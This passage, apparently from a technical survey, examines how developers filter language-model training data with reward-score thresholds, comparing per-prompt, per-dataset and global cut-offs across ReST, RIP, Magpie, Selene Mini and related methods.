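Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, applied a similar loop to machine translation, where each prompt is a sentence to translate. In the Grow step, the policy writes many translations of each sentence, and the developers add them to the original human translations. In the Improve step, a filter selects the training data:

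F(x, y; τ) = 1 if R(x, y) > τ, and 0 otherwise

R is the reward, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and τ is a single reward threshold applied to all sentences. They fine-tune the policy on the translations that pass, raise τ, and fine-tune again on the smaller set. After several Improve steps, the latest policy generates new translations. The thresholds came from the sequence 0.0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, where 0.0 keeps the full data set. The first nonzero threshold was always above the average reward of the data.

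On a German–English data set, the policy trained only on human translations had an average reward of 70.9 on a scale of 0 to 100. The average was 71.9 after training on unfiltered samples and 77.8 after four Improve steps. Another round of sampling, with three Improve steps, raised it to 83.1. PPO, with about as much data as one Grow step, reached 71.6.

Gulcehre and colleagues describe RAFT as a special case of ReST, with one Improve step per Grow step and a threshold at a fixed quantile of the current rewards. That description fits RAFT's global ranking, whereas local ranking amounts to a different threshold for each prompt.

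A filter of this kind changes how often each prompt appears in the training data. If p(x) is a prompt's share before filtering, its share afterwards is proportional to

p(x) · P(R(x, y) > τ | x)

where the second factor is the fraction of its responses that pass. In the German–English experiment, the policy wrote 100 translations per sentence. Suppose that one sentence's translations average one standard deviation above the threshold and another's average two below it. About 84 translations of the first pass, and about 2 of the second. The second sentence still has a 90% chance of at least one pass, so a large sample protects it from disappearing altogether, but the first sentence has 37 times as much weight. If τ rises by one standard deviation, the ratio grows to about 370. The human translations do not restore the balance, because they have to pass the threshold too.

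Whether this is an error depends on the reward function. ReST used Metric X, a learned metric that scores a translation against its source sentence, without a human reference. Gulcehre and colleagues do not give Metric X's training loss, but they trace its training data to human evaluations from a 2021 shared task at WMT, the main machine translation conference. Evaluators there usually score translations one at a time. If the developers fitted Metric X to such scores, it is a regression reward model, and the objection about free prompt offsets does not apply.

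What remains is the effect of difficulty. Some sentences are harder to translate, so all their translations may deserve lower scores, and a threshold would remove them for that reason. Gulcehre and colleagues recognised that a single threshold could leave harder sentences with no training data, and tested two alternatives on the German–English data. The first kept a fixed top percentage of each sentence's translations. The second set a separate threshold for each sentence:

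τ(x) = γ · (highest score for x) + (1 − γ) · (mean score for x)

γ increased from one Improve step to the next. Prompt offsets cancel under this rule, as they do in local ranking. Both alternatives gave results similar to the single threshold's. Gains from the percentage rule levelled off once the filter kept only the top 10%.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to directly comparing cross-prompt and within-prompt selection, and it found little difference. But it covers only one language pair and one kind of task, and its reward function's absolute scores probably carry information, so it does not show that a shared threshold would be harmless for a Bradley–Terry model scoring both code and conversation. It also measured outcomes by average Metric X score, in which gains on easy sentences can offset losses on hard ones. Human raters preferred every version of ReST to the supervised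 baseline, but they ranked the versions differently from Metric X.

### Recipes of 2025 and 2026

Ranking responses within each prompt became the usual method when a reward model selects them. *Llama 2* (2023), the report on Meta's open chat models, describes keeping the best answer to each prompt, and *OpenRLHF* (2024), a software framework for RLHF, does the same. An example command in NVIDIA's documentation generates eight responses per prompt and keeps one. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes rejection sampling as ranking the responses to one prompt and keeping the top one or few. But large developers publish little about their current practice, and Lambert calls rejection sampling one of the most widely used and least documented methods in the field.

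Many recent recipes replace the reward model with a check for correctness. *LightReasoner* (2025) reports that recent work commonly keeps only reasoning whose final answer matches the known one. A correct answer counts the same for every prompt, so there is no arbitrary offset, and several recipes also limit how many responses each prompt can contribute:

- *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026), on recommender systems, takes the first of eight responses that passes the check, and at most one per prompt.
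- *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), on answering questions about weather data, requires full marks and keeps at most two responses per question.
- *ActICL* (2026), on learning from examples that include images, also requires full marks and keeps at most two per query.

These limits stop easy prompts from filling the data set with dozens of near-identical successes, which ReST's filter could allow, but they do not guarantee a better policy. In the recommender study, an 8-billion-parameter model's test score fell from 0.237 to 0.211 after rejection sampling.

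Prompts with no correct response still drop out, and nothing offsets the resulting change in the mix of prompts. In *Zephyrus-R1*, the 4-billion-parameter model earned full marks on 31.7% of its attempts, compared with 55.0% for the 27-billion-parameter model, so the smaller model has fewer successes to learn from. *EmbodiedMind* (2026), on models for robotics, removes unsolved prompts on purpose because they are too far beyond the model's current ability. Over several rounds, this may hurt performance. *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (2024) found that when models generate their own training data, it contains fewer and fewer hard problems. Adding a reference solution for each unsolved problem reduced the resulting loss of performance when the model had only one or two attempts per problem.

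Some recipes still select responses across prompts. *B-STaR* (2024) used a reward threshold of −0.1, tuned together with the randomness of sampling. Lambert's textbook presents "top overall pairs" as an alternative to picking the best response per prompt. In his example, with five prompts and four responses each, the top five overall include two responses to one prompt and none to another. His accompanying code has settings for both rules on a set of school mathematics problems, each with a random selection as a control.

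*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines the two methods. Its sample code picks the best of 16 responses to each prompt, then keeps that response only if it scores above a threshold shared by all prompts. Comparing responses to the same prompt cancels the offsets, but the shared threshold reintroduces them. In the four-prompt batch above, a threshold of 1.0 would discard the top-scoring responses to C and D, which are the two best responses in the batch.

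A gate can avoid this problem by measuring each response against a baseline for the same prompt. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) generates several pieces of reasoning for each training example and measures how much each one helps a model predict the item a user chose next. It keeps the most helpful piece only if it improves on the prediction made from the user's history alone. The cut-off is an improvement of zero for every example, and zero always means that the reasoning did not help.

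## Filtering synthetic and instruction data by a score threshold

Instruction data sets, which developers use for fine-tuning, usually pair each prompt with one answer written by a person or another language model. A developer who wants only good examples therefore cannot pick the best of several answers to the same prompt. The common method is to score every example with a reward model and keep those above a cut-off, so each decision to keep or drop an example depends on comparing scores across prompts.

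### Early filters: MoDS, Magpie and Llama 3

In *MoDS*, Du, Zong and Zhang (2023) proposed a way to choose a small training set for a particular language model. They first score each example with an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project and keep those above a threshold. In their sample scores, a short definition of economics gets 6.44, and the wrong answer "11" to 2³ + 3², which equals 17, gets −3.09.

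They filtered two pools with different cut-offs. For Alpaca, a set of 52,002 examples that Stanford researchers made with OpenAI's models, the cut-off was 0. For a mixture of Alpaca and five other data sets, 214,526 examples in all, it was 1. An Alpaca example with a score of 0.5 therefore passes when Alpaca is filtered alone but fails when Alpaca is part of the mixture. The cut-off controls how selective the developers are with a given pool and has no fixed meaning as a standard of quality.

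After applying the threshold, Du and colleagues pick a varied subset of the surviving examples and fine-tune a model on it. They then use the same reward model to find prompts that the new model answers badly (covered in the next section). For the mixture, a prompt joins this second group only if its existing answer scores above 1 and the new model's answer scores below −1, so the two scores must differ by more than 2 points. The prompt offset cancels in that difference, which makes the two cut-offs together somewhat sounder than either alone, although a prompt with a very high or very low offset will still fail one of them.

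The final training set had 4,000 examples, under 2% of the mixture. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on it beat the same model trained on the whole mixture, with ChatGPT and GPT-4 as judges. The experiment compared the full procedure with no selection, so it gives little evidence about the threshold.

*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) generates instruction data by giving a chat-tuned Llama 3 model only the marker that opens a user's turn. The model continues with a plausible user request, and a second pass produces the answer. Developers can then filter the data with eight metrics, and the paper provides six ready-made combinations of them.

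One metric is the score that a reward model called FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 gives the answer. Another is the reward difference:

reward difference = r(x, chat model's answer) − r(x, base model's answer)

The base model is Llama 3 before chat tuning. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the prompt's offset cancels in the difference between their scores, and a difference of zero always means that the reward model rates them equally. Xu and colleagues take a positive difference as a sign that the example could help in fine-tuning.

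The difference measures how much the chat model's answer improves on the base model's, not how good it is. Suppose the base and chat models score 3.0 and 3.5 on an easy question, and −1.5 and 0.5 on a hard one. The differences are 0.5 and 2.0, so a cut-off of 1 keeps only the answer to the hard question, even if scores are comparable across prompts and the easy question has the better answer. A developer may want to choose prompts this way, because the base model has less to learn from a question it already answers well. The base model's answer is also a single sample, so an unusually bad one makes an ordinary example look valuable.

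Xu and colleagues build preference pairs without a score threshold. They sample several responses to each selected prompt, then use the highest-scoring one as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected response.

Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes a relative cut-off that treats a reward score in the top quartile as a signal of high quality. If every score in the pool rose by 5 points, the same examples would pass, whereas a fixed cut-off of 0 or 1 would let more through. But a quartile cut-off keeps a quarter of any pool, however good or bad the examples are, and it does not correct for score offsets that differ between prompts.

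### Selene Mini and thresholds per data set

Selene Mini is an 8-billion-parameter language model that Atla trained to judge other models' responses. It writes a critique and then a verdict, which can be a score, a class label such as yes or no, or a choice between two responses. Atla trained it on 577,000 examples from 16 public data sets (*Atla Selene Mini*, 2025).

The developers expected four of the largest data sets to vary widely in quality, so they scored the examples with ArmoRM, the multi-output reward model described earlier, and removed those below a threshold. They chose a separate threshold for each data set through training runs on one data set at a time. They used the same kind of run to decide whether to include each filtered data set in the final mixture.

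This procedure does not require ArmoRM scores to mean the same thing in every data set. If ArmoRM scores every example in one data set two points too low, the best threshold for that data set is also two points lower, and the developers will find it through the training runs if they try values in that region. A single threshold for all four data sets would have removed too many examples from that one.

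An appendix reports how much the filter helped. For each data set, the developers compared a filtered subset with a random subset of the same size, for instance 20,000 examples each. Matching the sizes matters because filtering changes the amount of training data as well as its quality. They measured how often the judge trained on each subset picked the better response in held-out preference data, and how closely its scores followed the labels in held-out data with absolute ratings.

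Filtering was highly effective for some data sets and made less difference for others. The report plots the effects, but its text does not give the thresholds or the shares of data kept, so another developer could not reuse them. Reusing them would probably be unwise anyway, because the effect varied so much between data sets.

Several things could explain the variation. A filter helps little when a data set's examples are all about equally good. ArmoRM may also judge some kinds of response more accurately than others. In some data sets, the scores may differ mostly by type of prompt, so the filter would change the mix of tasks more than the quality of the answers. Comparison with a random subset doesn't separate these explanations, because a random subset keeps the original mix of prompts, while a filtered subset can change both the mix and the quality. A developer could separate them by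 also filtering within each type of prompt, which keeps the mix fixed.

The share of variation in ArmoRM scores that comes from differences between prompts depends on which ArmoRM output the developers used, and the report does not specify which. On HelpSteer2, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that this share was much higher for the combined score than for the helpfulness score, so on similar data a threshold on the combined score would mostly filter by prompt.

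A further problem is that a judge needs bad responses in its training data. In one training example from the report, a user asks for help with a funny author's note, the response largely repeats the request, and the correct verdict is 1 out of 5. If ArmoRM scored the responses themselves, a high threshold would remove many examples like this one and leave the judge with mostly good responses. The effect should be worst in data sets with absolute ratings, where low ratings would become rare. It is unclear from the report which text ArmoRM scored, so this is only a possible reason for the weaker effects.

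If a developer also tries several thresholds and reports the best one on the same held-out data, part of the measured gain is luck. Benchmarks from outside the training data are a fairer test. On eleven of these, the finished model averaged 0.756 across types of task, compared with 0.660 for the Llama model it started from. But that gain comes from the whole recipe, including the synthetic critiques and the choice of data sets.

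The developers filtered those critiques differently. For each example, they had generated one critique supporting the right verdict and one supporting a wrong verdict. The text did not match its own verdict in 0.8% of the critiques for right verdicts and 23.7% of those for wrong ones. A language model checked each critique for this, and the developers removed the inconsistent critiques for right verdicts. A check like this needs no threshold, since a critique that contradicts its verdict is faulty whatever the prompt.

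### A cut-off at zero

In the LLMSR@XLLM25 competition, language models were given logic questions with worked solutions. For each one, a model had to list the question's conditions, split the solution into statements, find the evidence for each statement and decide whether the evidence supported it. The organisers provided 24 labelled examples. The paper *LLMSR@XLLM25* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the third-place entry.

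They had GPT-4o annotate questions from LogiQA, a collection of logic problems. A check for malformed or trivial output reduced the 7,376 questions to 1,940 examples. They then scored each example with GRM-Llama3.2-3B, a reward model they selected for its high ranking, and kept those scoring above 0.

The reward model scored each annotation twice, once seeing only the instruction and the annotation, and once with five solved examples similar to the question added to the prompt. Yuan and colleagues filtered by the first score, by the second, and by their average, and fine-tuned a separate set of models on each filtered dataset. The table shows F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and combine the share of correct items that a model finds with the share of its items that are correct.

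| Training set | Examples | Question conditions | Statements | Evidence | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward filter | 1,940 | 56.87 | 36.72 | 10.80 | 5.20 |
| Score without solved examples above 0 | 1,309 | 62.76 | 38.05 | 12.79 | 7.15 |
| Score with solved examples above 0 | 1,377 | 65.89 | 38.26 | 14.45 | 7.70 |
| Average score above 0 | 1,346 | 66.71 | 39.21 | 14.92 | 8.98 |

The filters kept between 67% and 71% of the examples, and every filtered set gave better results than the unfiltered one. There was no comparison with a random subset of equal size. Randomly removing a third of a small training set would not normally help, so the improvement of almost 10 points on question conditions is probably not due to size alone. However, every model trained for five passes through its data, so the smaller sets also meant fewer training steps, which could have helped if the longer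 run had begun to overfit. The paper also misstates two gains, reporting 4.76 points for evidence and 3.41 for statements when the differences between its scores are 4.12 and 2.49.

All three filters used a cut-off of 0, so the experiment does not show whether 0 was a good choice. Bradley–Terry training does not make 0 a boundary between good and bad answers. Dong and colleagues trained two reward models on the same pairs, and the average scores they gave the same policy differed by almost 10 points. If GRM-Llama3.2-3B learned only from pairs, it kept two-thirds of the data here partly because of where its training happened to put 0.

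The two scoring methods show the same problem on a smaller scale. Adding five solved examples to the prompt let 68 more annotations pass, even though the annotations themselves had not changed.

This pipeline suited a shared threshold in one respect, because all the prompts came from one collection of logic problems and used the same instruction. The threshold did not have to work for both code and conversation, for example. Some differences between questions surely remained, but the largest known sources of uneven score levels, such as the type of task, hardly varied.

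### A judge with a written scale

A developer can also use a scorer whose scores have defined meanings. *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) turns ordinary web documents into more than a billion pairs of instructions and answers. It matches each document with suitable templates from a set of about 18 million made from real user queries, fills in the blanks, and takes most of each answer word for word from the document. The pairs replace raw text in pre-training, the first long phase of training.

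In the last step, Flow Judge, a 3.8-billion-parameter language model, rates each pair from 1 to 5 on a written scale, and Patel and colleagues keep those rated 4 or 5. A 1 means the answer is irrelevant or off-topic, and a 5 means it addresses the query without extraneous, vague or repetitive content. In practice, the filter also removes badly filled templates and answers with no basis in the document.

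To test the filter, they pre-trained 1.8-billion-parameter models on filtered and unfiltered pairs from two document collections, one of about 23 billion tokens (the word pieces that language models process) and one of about 300 billion. All the models they compared trained on the same number of tokens, so the amount of data can't explain differences between them.

| Benchmark | 23 billion tokens, unfiltered | 23 billion tokens, filtered | 300 billion tokens, unfiltered | 300 billion tokens, filtered |
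|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixEval, standard (accuracy, %) | 30.1 | 31.7 | 33.3 | 33.0 |
| MixEval, hard (accuracy, %) | 20.2 | 19.2 | 21.8 | 21.8 |
| MT-Bench-101 (out of 10) | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.9 |

AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare the responses of two models directly. The filtered model beat the unfiltered one in 61.4% of these comparisons on the larger collection but only 46.5% on the smaller. Patel and colleagues conclude that the filter improves performance overall, especially on AlpacaEval. The evidence for this is good on the larger collection but mixed on the smaller one, where the filtered model won more often against the other baselines but lost to the unfiltered model.

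The written scale has an advantage over a bare reward score, such as a 0 from GRM-Llama3.2-3B, because anyone can read what a 4 is supposed to mean, dispute it and check a sample of the pairs by hand. But the judge may still apply the definition differently to a recipe and a medical question.

Results for other judges suggest this concern is real. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski asked three general-purpose language models to rate the responses in HelpSteer2 from 1 to 5. The most likely rating was 5 for 55%, 69% and 77% of the responses, depending on the judge. With these judges, a rule that keeps everything rated 4 or higher would filter out little. Their ratings also clustered by prompt, with between-prompt shares of 0.32 to 0.50, unlike the human ratings. Flow Judge may behave better, since its developers trained it specifically for rating. One could test this by having people rate pairs that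 Flow Judge had marked 4 and checking whether their average rating was the same for each kind of prompt.

According to Du and colleagues, AlpaGasus, an older filter of this type, had ChatGPT score the 52,002 Alpaca examples and kept about 9,000. A model trained on those examples outperformed the original Alpaca model, though again the comparison was with training on the full data set.

The filters differ in how much their tests can show, mainly because of what the developers compared them with.

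| Pipeline | Scorer | Cut-off | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | OpenAssistant reward model | 0 or 1, depending on the pool | whole method against the full data set |
| Xu and colleagues | FsfairX, among eight metrics | depends on the configuration | six filter configurations |
| *Atla Selene Mini* | ArmoRM | one per data set, chosen by training runs | random subset of equal size |
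| Yuan and colleagues | GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 0 | the larger unfiltered set |
| Patel and colleagues | Flow Judge | 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 | unfiltered data, same number of tokens |

### Using one threshold on a second data set

A developer may want to reuse a good threshold from one data set on the next. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested such reuse with six reward models. They split HelpSteer's 378 prompts in half and found the score threshold that kept 30% of the responses in one half. They applied this threshold to the other half and to HelpSteer2, then repeated the test with the halves swapped. Each range in the table covers the two runs, and the ratings are human helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4.

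| Reward model | Kept on other half of HelpSteer | Kept on HelpSteer2 | Mean rating of kept responses, original half | Mean rating of kept responses, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 26–33% | 46–49% | 3.23–3.33 | 3.32–3.34 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 30% | 32–33% | 3.17–3.30 | 3.39 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 30–31% | 49–50% | 3.17–3.23 | 3.25 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 26–35% | 54–57% | 3.31–3.38 | 3.29 |
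| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 27–32% | 58–60% | 3.28–3.29 | 3.34–3.37 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 29–34% | 54–57% | 3.31–3.32 | 3.19–3.21 |

Within HelpSteer, the threshold carried over well. It kept 26% to 35% of the other half, and with fewer than 200 prompts in each half, chance alone could produce deviations of that size. On HelpSteer2, the same threshold kept 46% to 60% of responses for five of the six models. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread on both data sets, HelpSteer2 responses score about 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations higher on average.

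Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B is the exception, at 32% to 33%. It and URM both trained on HelpSteer2, but URM's share moved the most, so training on that dataset does not by itself explain Skywork's stability.

Part of the jump may be legitimate. HelpSteer2 contains responses from other sources, and if those responses are better, an absolute standard should keep more of them. The human ratings fit this explanation fairly well. For the five models that kept many more responses, the average rating of the kept responses was within about 0.13 points of its value on the original half, which is close to what an absolute standard should produce.

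These five models look worse at filtering out low-rated responses on HelpSteer2. Of the responses they kept, 3.4% to 8.5% had a human rating below 2, compared with 0.4% to 2.6% on the original halves. This comparison is imperfect, as is the one between averages, because different people rated the two data sets under different procedures. A rating of 1 in one may not match a rating of 1 in the other.

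How to handle this depends on the purpose of the filter. Someone who needs a fixed amount of data has to reset the threshold for each data set, or the second set will be almost twice as large as planned. Someone who wants a fixed level of quality could keep the threshold, but should have people rate a sample of what passes, because the scores alone are not enough to tell whether a new data set is better or merely scores higher. For ArmoRM, the reward model behind Selene Mini's filter, the share kept rose to between 54% and 57%, which supports the decision to give each data set its own threshold.

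### What a threshold per data set leaves in place

The four-prompt batch from the previous section shows how much separate thresholds can help. Suppose that prompts A and B come from one data set and prompts C and D from another. A shared threshold that keeps half of the eight responses keeps only the four from the first data set, which has the high offsets. Their average quality is 0.6.

Now suppose the developer sets a threshold of 2.35 for the first data set and −0.3 for the second, so that half of the responses in each pass. The developer keeps both responses to A, the first response to C and the second response to D. These four responses have an average quality of 1.2, close to the 1.3 from keeping the best response to each prompt.

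The remaining loss comes from the first data set. Prompt B's better response has a quality of 0.8 and a score of 2.3, while prompt A's worse response has a quality of 0.4 and a score of 2.4. Because A's offset is half a point higher than B's, A's worse response passes the threshold and B's better one does not. Any single threshold that keeps B's better response also keeps A's worse one.

More formally, the prompt offset has a part that all prompts in a data set share and a part specific to each prompt:

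score = quality + data set's offset + prompt's own offset

Adjusting the threshold for each data set compensates for the middle term but not the last, which the available measurements suggest can be large. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that a third to two-thirds of the variation in scores lies between prompts. They measured this separately within HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, so giving each data set its own threshold would not change those figures. It would not correct for the lower scores of responses to longer prompts either, since that pattern also appeared within a single data set. Some of the variation between prompts reflects real differences in quality, and a later section describes Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's test of whether removing this variation before filtering helps.

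How well one threshold per data set works therefore depends on how varied each data set is. The logic problems that Yuan and colleagues filtered resemble one another, so one threshold may be nearly enough. Du and colleagues filtered a mixture of general, medical, legal and financial questions, and even a single public collection such as Tulu combines mathematics, code and requests for information.

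A developer could also set a separate threshold for each type of task, or for each combination of task type and prompt length range. Smaller groups remove more of the offset, but also more of the real differences in quality. If a developer keeps the top 30% of every group, a group with nearly all wrong answers contributes the same share of its examples as a group with nearly all right answers. Choosing each threshold by training runs, as Atla's developers did, avoids this because a poor group can get a high threshold or be dropped. But more groups require more runs, and smaller groups make the differences between runs harder to distinguish from noise.

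## Choosing prompts by the lowest reward their responses receive

The filters in the previous section use scores to judge responses, but a developer who can sample many responses to a prompt can also use their scores to judge the prompt. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) do this in *R.I.P* with a method called Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP). They generate 64 responses to each prompt and use the lowest score as the main sign of the prompt's quality.

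Here the developer wants to measure differences between prompts, so a high between-prompt share of score variance is a problem only if the score levels reflect something other than prompt quality.

### How RIP filters prompts

RIP prepares data for direct preference optimisation (DPO). The policy generates the 64 responses and ArmoRM scores them. As in *Magpie*, the highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one in the training pair and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one.

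Yu and colleagues start from two hypotheses about unclear or contradictory prompts. Such prompts should lead to worse responses. They should also lead to more varied ones, because the policy has to guess what the user wants and its guesses differ. RIP therefore uses three measures, and a prompt must pass all of them:

| Measure | RIP keeps prompts with | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of the rejected response | high values | 0.126 |
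| Length of the rejected response | high values | 1,878 (probably characters) |
| Reward gap between chosen and rejected | low values | 0.042 |

Length is there because earlier studies had linked longer responses, including rejected ones, to better results.

The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT. After removing non-English prompts and about 70,000 near-identical requests for image descriptions, Yu and colleagues had 190,000 opening messages. They used 20,000 of them, because results levelled off beyond that number. They tried cut-offs at several percentiles of each measure, and the median worked best for all three. The thresholds in the table are those medians, and applying them together kept 4,538 of the 20,000 prompts.

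The next table gives scores on three benchmarks for models trained with and without the filter. The AlpacaEval score is a win rate against a reference model, corrected for the judge's preference for longer answers. Arena-Hard and WildBench consist of difficult requests from real users.

| Policy | Filter | Prompts | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | none | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
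| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | length and lowest reward | 6,762 | 57.1 | 42.3 | 45.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | full RIP | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | none | 40,000 | 54.3 | 70.5 | 55.3 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | full RIP | 17,725 | 67.7 | 82.9 | 58.8 |

For the smaller model, the full filter adds 9.4 points on AlpacaEval, 5.2 on Arena-Hard and 4.1 on WildBench. The paper's abstract gives these gains as 9.4%, 8.7% and 9.9%. The abstract's AlpacaEval figure is a difference in points, its WildBench figure is a relative increase, and its Arena-Hard figure matches neither.

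RIP also beat unfiltered sets at every size that Yu and colleagues tried, so the gain doesn't come from training on fewer examples.

### The offset in a minimum and in a gap

Write each score as a response's quality u plus the prompt offset c. Then, over the responses y₁, y₂, … to a prompt x:

lowest score = min u(x, yᵢ) + c(x)

highest score − lowest score = max u(x, yᵢ) − min u(x, yᵢ)

The offset shifts the lowest reward by its full amount, whether the policy writes two responses or 64, but cancels in the gap. It does not affect the length measure either, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the same response ranked last. Of RIP's three measures, only the lowest reward depends on comparing score levels across prompts.

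In the four-prompt batch from the section on rejection sampling, the lowest scores are 2.4 for A, 1.7 for B, −0.4 for C and −1.3 for D, so a rule that keeps the two prompts with the highest minimum keeps A and B. If the offsets were zero, the minimums would be 0.4, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, and the rule would keep C and D. A rule that prefers small gaps keeps A and B in both cases, because the offsets don't change the gaps, which are 0.6, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.1.

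Yu and colleagues tested each measure alone by training a model on the prompts that passed and measuring its mean ArmoRM score on 470 held-out prompts. Every model answers the same prompts, so prompt offsets cancel when the models' mean scores are compared. Training on all 20,000 prompts gave a score of 0.18305. The table shows gains over that score in thousandths.

| Measure used alone | Keeping the better half of prompts | Keeping the best quarter |
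|---|---|---|
| Highest reward of the 64 responses | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Average reward | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Lowest reward | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| Length of rejected response | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Small reward gap | 2.4 | 1.0 |

When each rule keeps half the prompts, the lowest reward and the gap do about equally well, so a developer loses almost nothing by using the gap, which contains no offset. The lowest reward does better only when the filter keeps fewer prompts.

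The highest, average and lowest rewards for a prompt all contain the same offset, yet choosing prompts by each of them gives very different gains. The advantage of the lowest reward must therefore come from the spread of scores within a prompt, which reflects how badly the policy's answers can go wrong. If a prompt's scores are spread symmetrically, the lowest score is below the mean by half the gap between the highest and lowest, so a cut-off on the lowest score is already partly a cut-off on the gap. Offsets could still be reducing the gains from all three.

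Results on a second data set, HelpSteer2, give more reason to doubt that RIP needs comparisons across prompts. The scores there are human ratings, and the best filter used only length. It kept 5,081 of 10,161 prompts and raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 25.2 to 34.6, a gain of 9.4 points, the same as on WildChat.

The reward gap avoids the offset, but researchers disagree about whether a large gap is good or bad. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) favours prompts whose responses vary most in reward, the opposite of RIP's rule. With Llama 3.1 8B and the UltraFeedback data set, training on the highest-variance half of the prompts gave an AlpacaEval win rate of 36.2%, against 34.9% for a random half and 34.8% for the lowest-variance half. Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues describe the findings on reward gaps as contradictory in *Are Easier or Harder Examples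 Better?* The findings may differ because a wide gap in raw chat logs often means the request is unclear, while in a curated set such as UltraFeedback it more often means the policy can do the task but doesn't do it reliably.

### A shift in topics and a partial fix

In *CoT-Self-Instruct*, Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on RIP, use a language model to write new training prompts, then filter the prompts by RIP's lowest-reward score. They found that using a single threshold for all topics shifted the mix of topics, because each topic category "has different score distributions". They don't report the size of the shift.

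The size of this shift depends on how selective the filter is. In the earlier example of code and questions, whose average scores were one standard deviation apart, keeping the top quarter of responses left a set that was 79% code. *CoT-Self-Instruct* keeps one generated prompt in 32, and a global threshold that strict would leave about 92% code in that example.

Their alternative works in four steps:

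1. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model sorts about 4,000 seed prompts into eight categories, such as writing and storytelling, or technical and programming.
2. The researchers build 5,000 few-shot prompts, which show a model examples of the kind of text it should write. Each contains two seeds from the same category, since mixing a story request with a coding request could give unnatural results.
3. The model writes 32 new instructions from each few-shot prompt.
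4. A reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scores responses to each instruction. The researchers keep the instruction whose lowest score is highest among the 32, for 5,000 instructions in total.

Every few-shot prompt contributes one instruction, so the filter cannot favour a category with high scores. The mix of categories depends on how many few-shot prompts the researchers build for each one. However, the seeds had already passed RIP's global thresholds on WildChat, so if those thresholds favoured some kinds of prompt, the examples within each category share that bias.

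The method still compares different prompts, because each of the 32 instructions from one pair of seeds is a separate prompt with its own offset. Their shared topic should make the offsets more alike, but the instructions still differ in other ways, such as length. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that responses to longer prompts score lower, so picking the top instruction in each group could favour short ones.

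Choosing one winner out of 32 also magnifies any remaining offset. Suppose quality and offset vary independently within a group, with the same standard deviation. On average, the winner's quality and offset are then each about 1.5 standard deviations above the group average. Without offsets, the winner's quality would average about 2.1 standard deviations above it.

The filter helped only slightly on the new prompts. Training on 5,000 pairs with the filter rather than without it raised the average score across AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, each with two judges, from 53.9 to 54.7. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, AlpacaEval rose from 58.5 to 63.2, but Arena-Hard fell from 62.0 to 60.2. On human-written WildChat prompts the average rose from 46.8 to 50.7, and Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues attribute this larger gain to human data being noisier. They report no run with a global threshold, so their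 results don't show whether keeping the topics balanced made the trained model better.

For mathematics and science problems, they kept a global cut-off at the median of the lowest scores. This reduced 5,000 problems to 2,419 and raised average accuracy from 53.0% to 56.2%. They also tried a check without a reward model, which keeps a problem only if the answer generated with it matches the policy's most common answer. That check kept 2,926 problems, and average accuracy reached 57.2%.

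### Rewriting instructions that fall below a minimum

Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, also use the lowest reward to find weak prompts, but they rewrite those prompts instead of deleting them. The policy writes two responses to each prompt, and ArmoRM scores both. If the lower score is under 0.13, GPT-4o rates the prompt on seven criteria, such as clarity and answerability, and rewrites it using that feedback. The policy then writes two new responses, and the loop repeats until both score at least 0.13 or it has run three times.

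The threshold is close to RIP's 0.126, but the two are not equally strict, because the strictness of a threshold on the lowest score depends on how many responses each prompt has. If scores are normally distributed, the lower of two responses is on average about 0.6 standard deviations below the prompt mean, while the lowest of 64 is about 2.3 below.

One of their analyses supports using the minimum reward to measure prompt quality. They had a language model rate 1,500 instructions on the seven criteria, split the instructions into groups by rating, and sampled 16 responses to each instruction.

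| Instructions | Average best score of 16 | Average worst score of 16 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-rated | 0.150 | 0.092 | 0.058 |
| Low-rated | 0.128 | 0.063 | 0.065 |

Low-rated instructions have lower minimum scores and slightly wider gaps between their best and worst scores, as both of RIP's hypotheses predict. But most of the difference is a shift in the whole range, with the best scores about 0.02 lower and the worst about 0.03 lower, while the gaps differ by less than 0.01. This shift makes bad prompts easier to find by their minimum than by their gap. As with the link between prompt quality and reward that Djuhera and colleagues found, the shift could come from worse answers or from lower scores for any response to an unclear instruction, so a low minimum doesn't necessarily mean that the answers are worse.

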